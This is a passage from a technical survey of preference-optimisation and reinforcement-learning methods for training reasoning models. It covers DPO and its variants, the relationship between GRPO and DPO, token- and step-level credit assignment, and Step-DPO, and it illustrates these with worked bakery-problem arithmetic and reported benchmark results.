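Human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Raheja and Pochhi mention people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and annotators who disagree with one another. Checked answers violate it for a different reason. The right answer always wins, but the model predicts a win rate of only 73% for a reward gap of 1, and cannot predict 100% for any finite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when this happens, the optimal policy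 gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

So DPO on checked pairs does not have the same optimum as RL on a reward of 1 or 0, even with the same $\beta$ and reference model. In the bakery example with $\beta = 1$, RL would settle at a 40% success rate, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the rate approaches 100%. This difference may matter little for mathematics, since nobody wants to preserve the wrong answers and many RL developers have dropped the KL penalty. But $\beta$ no longer fixes how far the policy moves from the reference model. In practice, the learning rate and the stopping point determine much of that distance.

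A shortage of data can make human preferences look more certain than they are. If people would prefer one response 80% of the time but the dataset records a single comparison, the preference looks certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that RLHF has some accidental protection against this, because its separate reward model usually underfits and never reaches the infinite rewards that the data imply. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

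Coverage is the harder problem for reasoning. In the original recipe, both responses in a pair come from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi review a theorem showing that methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover whatever any policy might write, whereas online RL needs coverage only of what the best policy writes. A few samples may come close enough for a two-sentence summary, but a 10,000-token trace will almost never occur twice. As the policy changes, it will reach half-finished arguments and make mistakes that no pair contains, and the loss has no term for these. Resampling the pairs during training improves coverage.

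Traces from another model fit the premise even less well. DPO can still train on them, but the reference model may assign them extremely low probabilities, and Raheja and Pochhi warn that the log-ratio is a poorly calibrated reward when probabilities are that low.

The mismatch between what the judge compares and what enters the loss is peculiar to reasoning models. A judge usually looks only at the final answer $a$, but the loss uses the joint probability of that answer and one particular trace $z$. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, argue that the correct quantity is the answer's total probability over all traces that could lead to it,

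$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x) = \sum_{z}\pi_\theta(z, a\mid x),$$

which is as impossible to compute as $Z(x)$. Trainers use one sampled trace instead, and the result is noisy. Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses per question from three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the variance of the log-probability was 10.17 times as high for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 3.68 times as high for the 1.5-billion one and 1.23 times for the 8-billion one.

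"Correct" is a little strong, though, because the derivation also works if $y$ stands for the whole response, including the trace, and the reward depends only on the answer. The best policy then multiplies the probability of every trace leading to a given answer by the same factor, so it is also optimal for the summed version. Using one sampled trace makes training noisier but doesn't change the optimum.

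To reduce the noise, Zhu and colleagues average the usual DPO loss with a second DPO loss on answers that the model gives with an empty trace. They trained on general chat prompts, using a reward model to judge the final answers, and then tested the models on six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO averaged with empty-trace loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 44.7% | 47.8% | 48.7% |
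| R1-Qwen-7B | 60.5% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.7% | 75.2% | 76.1% |

Ordinary DPO did not reduce average maths accuracy here, even though the pairs were not about maths and training cut sequences off at 4,096 tokens. The case for noise as the main obstacle is less convincing, because the averaged loss beat DPO by 1.3 points on the model with the tenfold rise in variance and still by 0.9 points on the model where variance barely rose. The averaged loss also uses a second set of pairs, which could account for some of the gain.

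Preference pairs can also teach a model to be brief, with a short solution as the chosen response and a long one as the rejected response. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a loss for this purpose. However, *ChainPrune* (2026) describes a decline in reasoning performance when models are trained on short chosen responses with DPO or its variant SimPO. It attributes the decline to entangled gradients for the two responses, which tend to make their probabilities rise or fall together instead of moving apart.

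### IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Researchers have published many variants of the DPO loss, and four of them appear often enough in work on reasoning to describe here.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO (identity preference optimisation) as a remedy for the infinite reward gap. It replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, so that training aims for a fixed difference of $1/(2\beta)$ between the two log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which is the difference in the worked example, so IPO would make no update on that pair, while DPO would keep pushing the two traces apart with a weight of 0.38. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the squared error discourages the policy from straying too far from the reference model's relative probabilities.

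KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only single responses labelled good or bad, not pairs, and scores each one as a gain or loss relative to a baseline. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method matches or outperforms pairwise methods. Working without pairs is useful when the labels come from checking answers, because a problem that the model always fails can still supply bad examples, whereas DPO cannot form a pair from it. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, also cites its tolerance of unequal numbers of good and bad labels as an advantage.

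SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses, and requires the chosen one's to be higher by a set margin. *SimPO* (2024) presents this as a way to align the training reward with the likelihood that guides generation.

Dividing by length matters a lot for long traces. DPO's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a margin of 3 with $\beta = 0.1$ requires the two responses' log-ratios to differ by 30. If the change is spread evenly, each token's probability has to move by about 15% in a pair of 100-token solutions, but by only 0.15% in a pair of 10,000-token traces. DPO's loss on long traces can therefore approach zero when the policy has hardly changed at any single token.

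ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss and uses no reference model. The term compares the odds, $p/(1-p)$, of the preferred and rejected responses, where $p$ is a length-normalised probability (*RainbowPO*, 2024). *ORPO* (2024) argues that the odds ratio is more stable than a plain probability ratio, which would suppress the rejected response too strongly in a model that has not yet adapted to the task.

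Lambert thinks the choice of loss matters far less than the base model and the data. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of SimPO with DPO fits that view. SimPO's average on the six maths tests matched DPO's for the 8-billion-parameter model, but was 0.6 points lower for the 7-billion one and 1.9 points lower for the 1.5-billion one. However, one small change to the loss had a large effect in the work that first used preference pairs successfully for reasoning.

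### Right and wrong solutions as pairs

Before 2024, preference tuning had mostly improved models' conversational ability. Pang and colleagues note that earlier methods, which repeatedly sampled responses and trained on new preference pairs, brought modest gains on reasoning tests and sometimes lowered scores. In two of the methods they discuss, SPIN and Self-Rewarding LLMs, the preference labels are only loosely connected to whether the reasoning is correct. SPIN treats a human-written answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, even when the model's answer is right. In Self-Rewarding LLMs, the model judges its own responses, but language models at the time were bad at verifying solutions to maths problems.

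Pang and colleagues' method, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, pairs the current model's correct solutions to each training problem with its incorrect ones. On GSM8K, with 10 pairs per problem, this produced between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs per round from about 7,500 problems. The model trained on these pairs then becomes both the starting point and the reference model for the next round.

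Each preference pair needs both a correct and an incorrect solution. Because the model might have no correct solution to a GSM8K problem, Pang and colleagues supplied the human-written one. Wrong answers became scarce in later rounds, so they also raised the sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the number of pairs still fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

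Their other change is to the loss. DPO's margin depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the worked example these were +2 and −3, but −1 and −6 would give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss, even though the correct trace would then be only about a third as probable as it was under the reference model. Pang and colleagues add a term that rewards the likelihood of the correct solution itself, averaged over its tokens:

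$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen solution, and they set $\alpha = 1$ and, for GSM8K, $\beta = 0.1$. The results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were as follows:

| Test | Before training | SFT on right solutions | DPO, one round | DPO plus likelihood term, one round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
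| GSM8K | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 73.1% | 81.6% (round 4) |
| MATH | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 17.7% | 20.8% (round 3) |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% (round 3) |

Sorting pairs by correctness was not enough alone. Ordinary DPO on the same GSM8K pairs did worse than simply imitating the correct solutions, and it brought no gain on MATH. Starting DPO from a model already fine-tuned on the correct solutions did not help either, scoring 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH. On GSM8K, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during ordinary DPO, as the −1 and −6 example allows, but rose with the added term.

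How much each half of the loss contributed, however, differed across the three tests. On MATH, one round with the full loss came out less than a point ahead of SFT on right solutions, so most of the first gain could have come from imitation. On ARC-Challenge, ordinary DPO supplied most of the improvement and the likelihood term added two points. The combination clearly beat both of its parts only on GSM8K. Pang and colleagues do not know whether the likelihood term is necessary for solutions from other sources, since their chosen and rejected solutions came mostly from the model in training and were already fairly probable, and later researchers dispute the term's value.

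ARC-Challenge also tested how well the method tolerates bad labels. With about four options per question, a guess is right about a quarter of the time, so some chosen solutions must have reached the correct letter through faulty reasoning, but accuracy still rose. The opposite error occurs with the bakery trace ending in 6, where the loss lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the mistake. Later methods avoid this by building pairs from individual steps.

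These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Llama-2-70B-Chat solved one MATH problem in eight before training and about one in five afterwards, and Pang and colleagues discarded any solution too long for its context window. On GSM8K the gain shrank with each round, from 17.5 points to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. They attribute this to reusing the same fixed set of problems. Their experiments showed that a preference loss can teach reasoning from checked answers alone, but the solutions were far shorter than R1-Zero's traces.

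## GRPO and DPO compared when only the final answer is scored

Pang and colleagues' preference pairs and GRPO's groups both consist of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude that GRPO is really DPO with pairs that the model generates as it trains. Their argument requires that the two methods' gradients point the same way, that group size affects only gradient noise, and that the remaining differences are incidental. The first condition holds for right-or-wrong rewards, but the other two need more qualification.

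### The shared direction

Bay and Yearick's identity for GRPO's gradient takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a fraction $\hat p$ of a group's responses is right. The mean reward is then $\hat p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, so GRPO's formula gives every right response one advantage and every wrong response another:

$$A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

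As before, $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that favour the right and the wrong responses. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the group's gradient is

$$\hat p\,A_+\,\bar s_+ + (1-\hat p)\,A_-\,\bar s_- \;=\; \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

The two terms have equal weight because rarer responses get larger advantages. In the bakery group with two right answers out of eight, the right ones contribute 0.25 × 1.73 = 0.433 and the wrong ones 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.433.

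DPO's update on a single pair is $\beta w\,(s_c - s_r)$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the corresponding directions for the chosen and rejected responses. Like GRPO's update, it subtracts the wrong response's direction from the right response's. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) rewrites GRPO's difference of averages as a sum over every right–wrong pair in the group, with the same weight for each pair. The bakery group contains 2 × 6 = 12 such pairs, each with a weight of 0.433/12, or about 0.036. The GRPO update on this group therefore resembles a DPO update on all 12 pairs at once.

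Measurements are consistent with this. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) examined the gradients of a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K and found that each update moved the weights along only about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight responses. The model still learned faster with larger groups, because they gave better estimates of the average gradients for right and wrong responses. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) proves, for responses of equal length, that the size of the update also depends on how far apart these two averages are. A group split evenly between right and wrong responses can thus produce a small update if their gradients point in similar directions.

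### GRPO with two responses

If GRPO learns from the contrast between right and wrong responses, one of each should be enough. In a group of two, GRPO gives the right response an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1, and ignores the prompt if both are right or both are wrong. Wu and colleagues show that these advantages are sensible when averaged over many groups, even though two responses seem too few to estimate the expected reward. With success rate $p$, a right response has a wrong partner with probability $1-p$, so its average advantage is $1-p$. A wrong response averages $-p$. Dr. GRPO would assign the same advantages if it knew the true success rate, so using pairs removes only the extra weight that GRPO with larger groups gives to very easy and very hard problems.

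Wu and colleagues also argue that subtracting the wrong response's gradient reduces noise, provided the two responses' gradients are correlated. They expect a correlation because the same model wrote both responses to the same prompt. How strong it must be depends on what multiple of the wrong response's gradient is subtracted. In GRPO, the multiple is one. If the two gradients are equally noisy, this leaves $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of the right response's gradient alone, where $\rho$ is their correlation. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance by 60%, but one below 0.5 increases it.

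In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues compared groups of two with groups of 16 on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained for ten passes over about 7,500 problems, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. Their pass@1 scores, averaged here over five maths benchmarks, were as follows:

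| Starting model and training problems | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO subset | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% |

The 98.1% figure overstates the gain from training with groups of two, because it includes what the models could do before training. They already had 57% of the pass@1 performance they reached with groups of 16. Groups of two produced about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did overall, and 85% for the R1 model, the only one of the three that already wrote long reasoning traces. That model also had the largest single loss, on AIME 2025, where its pass@32 was 46.8% with groups of two and 56.4% with groups of 16.

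Hard problems may explain some of this. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of rollouts, groups of two are at least as likely to find a right answer as groups of 16, as long as the policy doesn't get worse during training. But in the runs in the table, each problem got 20 attempts with groups of two and 160 with groups of 16. If the success rate stays at 1%, the chance of at least one right answer is 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160. In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues replaced discarded pairs with new ones, and groups of two then scored higher than groups of 16 in less time.

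When Wu and colleagues shrank the groups, they also raised the number of prompts from 32 to 256, to keep 512 responses in each update, and multiplied the learning rate by eight. Shrinking the groups without these changes may give worse results. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) used DAPO to train models on problems with images. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 56.6% with groups of two to 59.3% with groups of eight, and larger groups brought no further gain.

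These runs are good evidence that GRPO can learn from pairs, as the contrastive reading predicts. But none of them used DPO, so they can't show that DPO's loss would have done equally well on the same pairs.

### Different weights on the same pair

DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the coefficient $\beta w$ falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.005 at a margin of 3. GRPO makes no such adjustment within a group. Its weights depend on how many responses were right, so a wrong response that the policy strongly favours gets the same weight as one it was unlikely to write again. The clip limits GRPO's updates, as does the factor $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, which shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%.

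*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) treats this as a defect. It also objects that, once clipping begins, GRPO's objective compares averages of clipped probability ratios, and widening the gap between those averages need not make the right response more likely than the wrong one. The paper's alternative, ConSPO, compares log-probabilities per token and puts more weight on right responses that score close to wrong ones and on wrong responses that score highly. Starting from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ConSPO averaged 44.4% on seven maths benchmarks, against 40.0% for GRPO and 41.2% for DAPO. ConSPO changes both the scores and the weights and adds a margin that grows during training, so the weights may account for only part of the gain.

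Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, has a more formal objection. He wrote an algorithm that reduces preference losses to a standard form, and applied it to 33 methods. Ten, including DPO itself, turned out to be algebraically the same. GRPO was not among them, because its treatment of a pair depends on what else is in the group. His counterexample has four responses to one prompt:

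| Response | Reward | Advantage in a group of *a* and *b* | Advantage in a group of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.0 | +1.00 | +1.31 |
| *b* | 0.6 | −1.00 | +0.40 |
| *c* | 0.3 | | −0.29 |
| *d* | −0.2 | | −1.43 |

The gap between *a* and *b* is 2.0 in the small group and 0.91 in the large one. (Gaikwad gets 0.89 by rounding the standard deviation up to 0.45.) GRPO makes *b* less probable in the small group and more probable in the large one. In DPO, the comparison between *a* and *b* is the same whether or not *c* and *d* are sampled.

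The counterexample is valid, but it is weaker for reasoning tasks than it looks. The advantage of *b* changes sign only when rewards are graded. When a checker marks answers only right or wrong, a right answer never gets a negative advantage, and the rest of the group affects only the advantage's size. The gap between *a* and *b* also changes only because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, which skips that step, *a* leads *b* by 0.4 in both groups, although *b*'s advantage still changes sign. With right-or-wrong rewards, a pair's weight still depends on the group. A right–wrong pair has a weight of 0.5 when it forms the whole group and 0.036 when it is one of the 12 pairs in the bakery group.

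The remaining difference is that GRPO usually samples responses from the model during training, while DPO usually takes them from a fixed dataset. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this by calling GRPO an online form of DPO. The difference is more a matter of habit than of the formulas, and researchers have also used DPO with fresh responses and GRPO with stored ones. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) cite the shared direction as a reason to train tool-using agents with a preference loss, which they consider to need less compute than GRPO. They build each pair during training from the best and worst of several fresh attempts.

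*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) starts from the GRPO side. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and the group-relative version subtracts the group's mean reward. The paper reads each update as one gradient step on a problem with a KL penalty, in which the current policy is the reference model. The solution to such a problem has to satisfy a condition for every pair of responses:

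$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

This condition does not depend on which model generated $y_1$ and $y_2$, so it provides part of the justification that GRPO otherwise lacks for using older samples. It also requires a fixed gap of $1/\beta$ between a right and a wrong response, so on this reading GRPO most closely resembles IPO, not DPO. Experiments are still needed to determine whether fresh samples improve results.

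### Which tokens get the credit

With only the final answer scored, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) sets out. DPO looks more discriminating, because its margin is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t})}\;-\;\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})}$$

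In DPO's gradient, every token of the chosen response has the same coefficient, $+\beta w$, and every token of the rejected one has $-\beta w$. Neither DPO nor GRPO identifies the token where a solution went wrong.

Both methods still get some information about which tokens mattered, because text shared between traces cancels. The two bakery traces both begin with "3 × 12 =", and then one continues with 36 and the other with 32. Each token in the opening has the same preceding text in both traces, so its log-ratio appears in DPO's margin once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The first token that affects the margin is the one where the traces diverge.

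In GRPO, a token that opens every response in the group gets the sum of all their advantages, which is zero. An opening shared by only some responses gets the sum of those responses' advantages. Suppose four of the eight bakery attempts write 36, including the two that end correctly, and the other four write 32. The 36 gets 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 ≈ +2.31, and the 32 gets 4 × (−0.58) ≈ −2.31. The update therefore discourages the actual mistake, writing 32, although no one labelled that step as wrong. Although two of the attempts that wrote 36 went wrong later, their correct first line is still reinforced because the two successful attempts share it.

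Length normalisation can break this cancellation. In the original GRPO, a shared opening gets the sum of $A_i/|y_i|$, which is usually not zero if the lengths differ. In a group of two with a right response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 200, each opening token gets 1/100 − 1/200 = +0.005 and becomes more probable, even though it led to failure as often as to success. If the wrong response were shorter, the opening would become less probable. SimPO has the same problem. Standard DPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO's token-level average preserve the cancellation because they give every token in the comparison the same divisor. In GRPO, clipping can also break the cancellation when a batch supplies several updates. Once a shared token's probability has risen past the upper limit, the right responses stop raising it but the wrong ones still lower it.

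Updates on text after the split don't cancel exactly, because the preceding tokens differ, but they may cancel approximately. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that when right and wrong responses contain similar tokens in similar contexts, their opposite advantages offset each other, leaving a stronger signal on tokens typical of right responses. In the paper's comparison, training on right responses alone mostly raised the probability of formatting tokens, while ordinary GRPO shifted the increase towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning. This also suggests why SFT on correct solutions is a weak form of training, since it has no wrong responses to offset the increase on boilerplate tokens.

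However, cancellation over many samples is slow. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) models a response's advantage as the sum of unseen contributions from its tokens. The update to any one token therefore also includes the contributions of all the others, which act as noise. If the contributions were independent and had equal variance, the advantage of a 1,000-token response would have 1,000 times the variance of a single token's contribution. Reasoning steps depend on one another, so that figure is only a guide, but it shows why the problem is worse for longer traces.

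### DPO as a token-level value function

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to* $Q^*$, argue that DPO can nevertheless learn which tokens matter. They treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far and the action $a_t$ is the next token. In reinforcement learning, $V^*(s)$ is the value of a state, meaning the total future reward that the best policy can expect from it, here after the KL penalty. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity once the policy has committed to action $a$. The best policy then obeys

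$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The log-ratio of each token equals its immediate reward plus the change it makes in the value of the text. Summing the log-ratios over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share that prompt, so its value cancels in the margin, just as $Z(x)$ did, leaving the ordinary DPO loss.

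The bakery problem shows how, under the equation, scoring only whole responses can still give excellent credit assignment to individual tokens. In the earlier case with $\beta = 1$ and a 20% success rate, the prompt's value is $\log Z \approx 0.30$. Suppose that writing 36 raises the reference model's chance of success to 40%. The value rises to $\log(0.4e+0.6) \approx 0.52$, so under the best policy that token has a log-ratio of +0.23. If writing 32 makes success impossible, the value falls to zero and the token has a log-ratio of −0.30. Any tokens after that error have log-ratios of zero, because the value stays at zero.

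The result holds only if both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, and if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the summed token rewards. Preferences based on checked answers violate the Bradley–Terry condition. Most importantly, the equation describes the best policy, which training may not reach. The paper notes that any language model is optimal for *some* token-level reward, so being optimal in this sense doesn't show that a model assigns credit to the right tokens. Because DPO's loss depends only on the sums, a policy that puts the whole margin on the 36 and the 32 has the same loss on that pair as one that spreads it over the following lines. Only training on many other pairs that contain the same mistake in different contexts can distinguish the two policies.

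The evidence is also thin for reasoning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and edited it, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level post to a management one. The trained model's log-ratios changed most at the altered words and little elsewhere. They call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies. In a second test, they used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step. If DPO's log-ratios measure value, searching for more likely text should produce better text. Five beams raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's by 10–15%, but more beams made the summaries much longer and worse.

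### GRPO as a process reward model

A process reward model scores individual steps, and trainers usually have to build one separately. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO already contains a simple one. When several responses share an opening, it scores the shared tokens by the average final reward of those responses. Two of the four bakery attempts that wrote 36 succeeded, so that step scores 0.5. The group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.433, so the step's advantage is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.433 = +0.577 in each of the four responses. Together, these give the +2.31 from before. The proof generalises this arithmetic, since a sum of advantages equals their average times their number.

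The theorem therefore describes GRPO's existing updates and adds no information to them. It shows that they estimate how often a partial solution leads to a right answer, which is close to what PPO trains its critic to predict.

Sullivan and Koller identify what they consider a flaw in GRPO, which multiplies the update to a shared step by the number of responses that contain it. If three responses share an opening, and one gets the best reward in the group while the other two fail, GRPO can lower the probability of that opening with an update three times as strong, which makes the best response harder to find again. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides the update by the number of responses sharing the step. Whether this is a flaw is debatable, because weighting steps by how often they occur makes the update follow the average reward. λ-GRPO gives up some of that accuracy for more exploration.

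λ-GRPO did better than GRPO in most of their tests. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with groups of six sampled answers, with and without a KL penalty. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 57.4% for λ-GRPO against 53.9% for GRPO with the penalty, and 55.8% against 48.4% without it. GRPO without the penalty was a weak baseline, since it scored below the untrained model's 51.8%. With Llama-3.2-1B, λ-GRPO scored 1.6 points higher than GRPO without the penalty and 0.2 points lower with it. The standard error on AIME 2024 alone was about nine points for the Qwen model.

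The equivalence assumes a token-level loss like DAPO's, which doesn't divide by each response's length separately, and a single update per batch, so that the clip never applies. It is also trivial unless responses share openings. Sullivan and Koller found that 99.8% of the groups in their six-response run had some overlap beyond what the whole group shared, but a group counts if just two responses have one extra token in common. The share of each response that overlapped with another is more informative, and it rose sharply as training went on and the policy became less varied.

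Their responses stopped at 4,096 tokens, and overlap matters less as traces get longer. If two samples from the same policy pick the same next token 99% of the time, they will share their first 99 or so tokens on average. That would cover most of a GSM8K solution but only 1% of a 10,000-token trace. After the samples diverge, every token in a trace has the same coefficient again.

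## Credit assignment with step-level signals

Step-level methods try to assign credit or blame to the steps that made the final answer right or wrong, so they need a measure of how much each step contributed.

### The advantage of a step

The usual measure is the change that a step makes in the chance of eventual success. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the policy reaches the right answer if it continues from the text $s$. If $s_t$ is the text before step $t$ and $s_{t+1}$ the text after it, the step's advantage is

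$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

After the last step, $V$ is simply the reward, 1 or 0. Suppose a model solves the bakery problem in half of its attempts, and one of its failures goes like this:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Step advantage | One penalty for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.50 | | |
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 rolls baked | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| 2. 36 − 20 = 16 rolls | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
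| 3. 16 × 4 = 64 bags | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4. 64 × 2 = 128 dollars | 0 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

The last column shows Dr. GRPO's penalty when half the group's answers are correct. The penalty is as large for the helpful first step as for the third step, which makes the solution fail. The step advantages give only step 3 a large penalty.

A correct step can have a negative advantage if it makes a correct final answer less likely. The subtraction in step 2 is right, but the line doesn't say that the result is the number of rolls still to be packed, which makes a mistake slightly more likely. The multiplication in step 4 is also right, but after it the model has no chance left to detect that 16 rolls cannot fill 64 bags.

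The four advantages add up to −0.50, the final reward of 0 minus the starting chance of 0.50. Any solution's advantages add up this way, because the values in between cancel. With exact values, step advantages give the same update as Dr. GRPO's single penalty when averaged over enough solutions, but with less noise, so the policy can learn from fewer samples.

### Estimating the chance of success

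To estimate $V(s)$, a trainer can feed the partial solution back to the policy, sample $K$ continuations, and compute the fraction the checker accepts. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses nine continuations per step by default, and 256 to approximate the true value closely.

Nine continuations are enough to detect a step with a large effect, but not one with a small effect. In the bakery example, the estimated advantage of step 3 would have a standard error of about 0.18, so a true value of −0.50 stands out. For step 2, the standard error is 0.23, almost five times the size of the effect. Even 256 continuations would only reduce it to 0.04. Training can tolerate this noise because the errors average out over many solutions, but the score of a single step is not very reliable.

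The number of continuation tokens grows quickly with solution length. If the four bakery steps have 50 tokens each, nine continuations from the start of every step come to about 4,500 tokens, or 22 times the length of the original solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment (Zhang, 2026), puts DeepSeek-R1's average response on AIME 2025 at about 23,000 tokens. A trace of that length, cut into 50-token steps, would need nearly 48 million tokens of continuations, more than 2,000 times its own length. A trace twice as long has twice as many steps to score, and its continuations are twice as long on average, so it needs four times as many continuation tokens.

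Several methods save computation by scoring fewer points in the reasoning. SPO, which Zhang describes, estimates advantages only at "cutpoints" where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to another. TEMPO arranges the samples as a tree, so that one continuation can help estimate the value of every branching point above it. Both still rely on the checker alone for evaluation.

### Process reward models

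Once trained, a process reward model (PRM) scores steps without sampling new continuations. Its training labels can come from people. *Let's Verify Step by Step* released PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits that paper with showing that supervising steps can improve reasoning.

Labels can also come from sampling. Math-Shepherd, as Zhang recounts, marks a step as correct if enough of its continuations reach the right answer, and OmegaPRM speeds up the search by repeatedly dividing the solution. A human annotator normally judges whether a step is correct, whereas a sampled label measures whether the model being sampled can still succeed from there. The sampled label may therefore misjudge the step itself, either because a weak model fails after a good step or because a strong model recovers from a bad one.

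### Preference pairs that split at a mistake

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) build pairs of responses that share an opening, to avoid penalising the correct early steps of a failed solution. They sample solutions from the model, keep the wrong ones, and have GPT-4 or a person find the first incorrect step. They then sample new continuations from the same model, starting just before that step, to get a correct next step.

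For the failed bakery solution, the shared opening is the first two steps. The chosen step is "16 ÷ 4 = 4 bags" and the rejected one is "16 × 4 = 64 bags". With $h$ for the opening, and $u_c$ and $u_r$ for the chosen and rejected steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_c\mid x,h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u_c\mid x,h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_r\mid x,h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u_r\mid x,h)}\right)\right]$$

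This is DPO's loss with the opening moved into the prompt, so training cannot lower the opening's probability as part of a rejected response. Text after the mistake does not enter the loss. The whole margin must therefore come from the few dozen tokens where the solutions diverge.

Training on about 10,000 such pairs for fewer than 500 steps raised accuracy on MATH by nearly three percentage points for models with over 70 billion parameters. After this training, Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K. Lai and colleagues also found that correct reasoning steps written by the model itself worked better than those written by people or GPT-4, which were too unlike the model's usual output.

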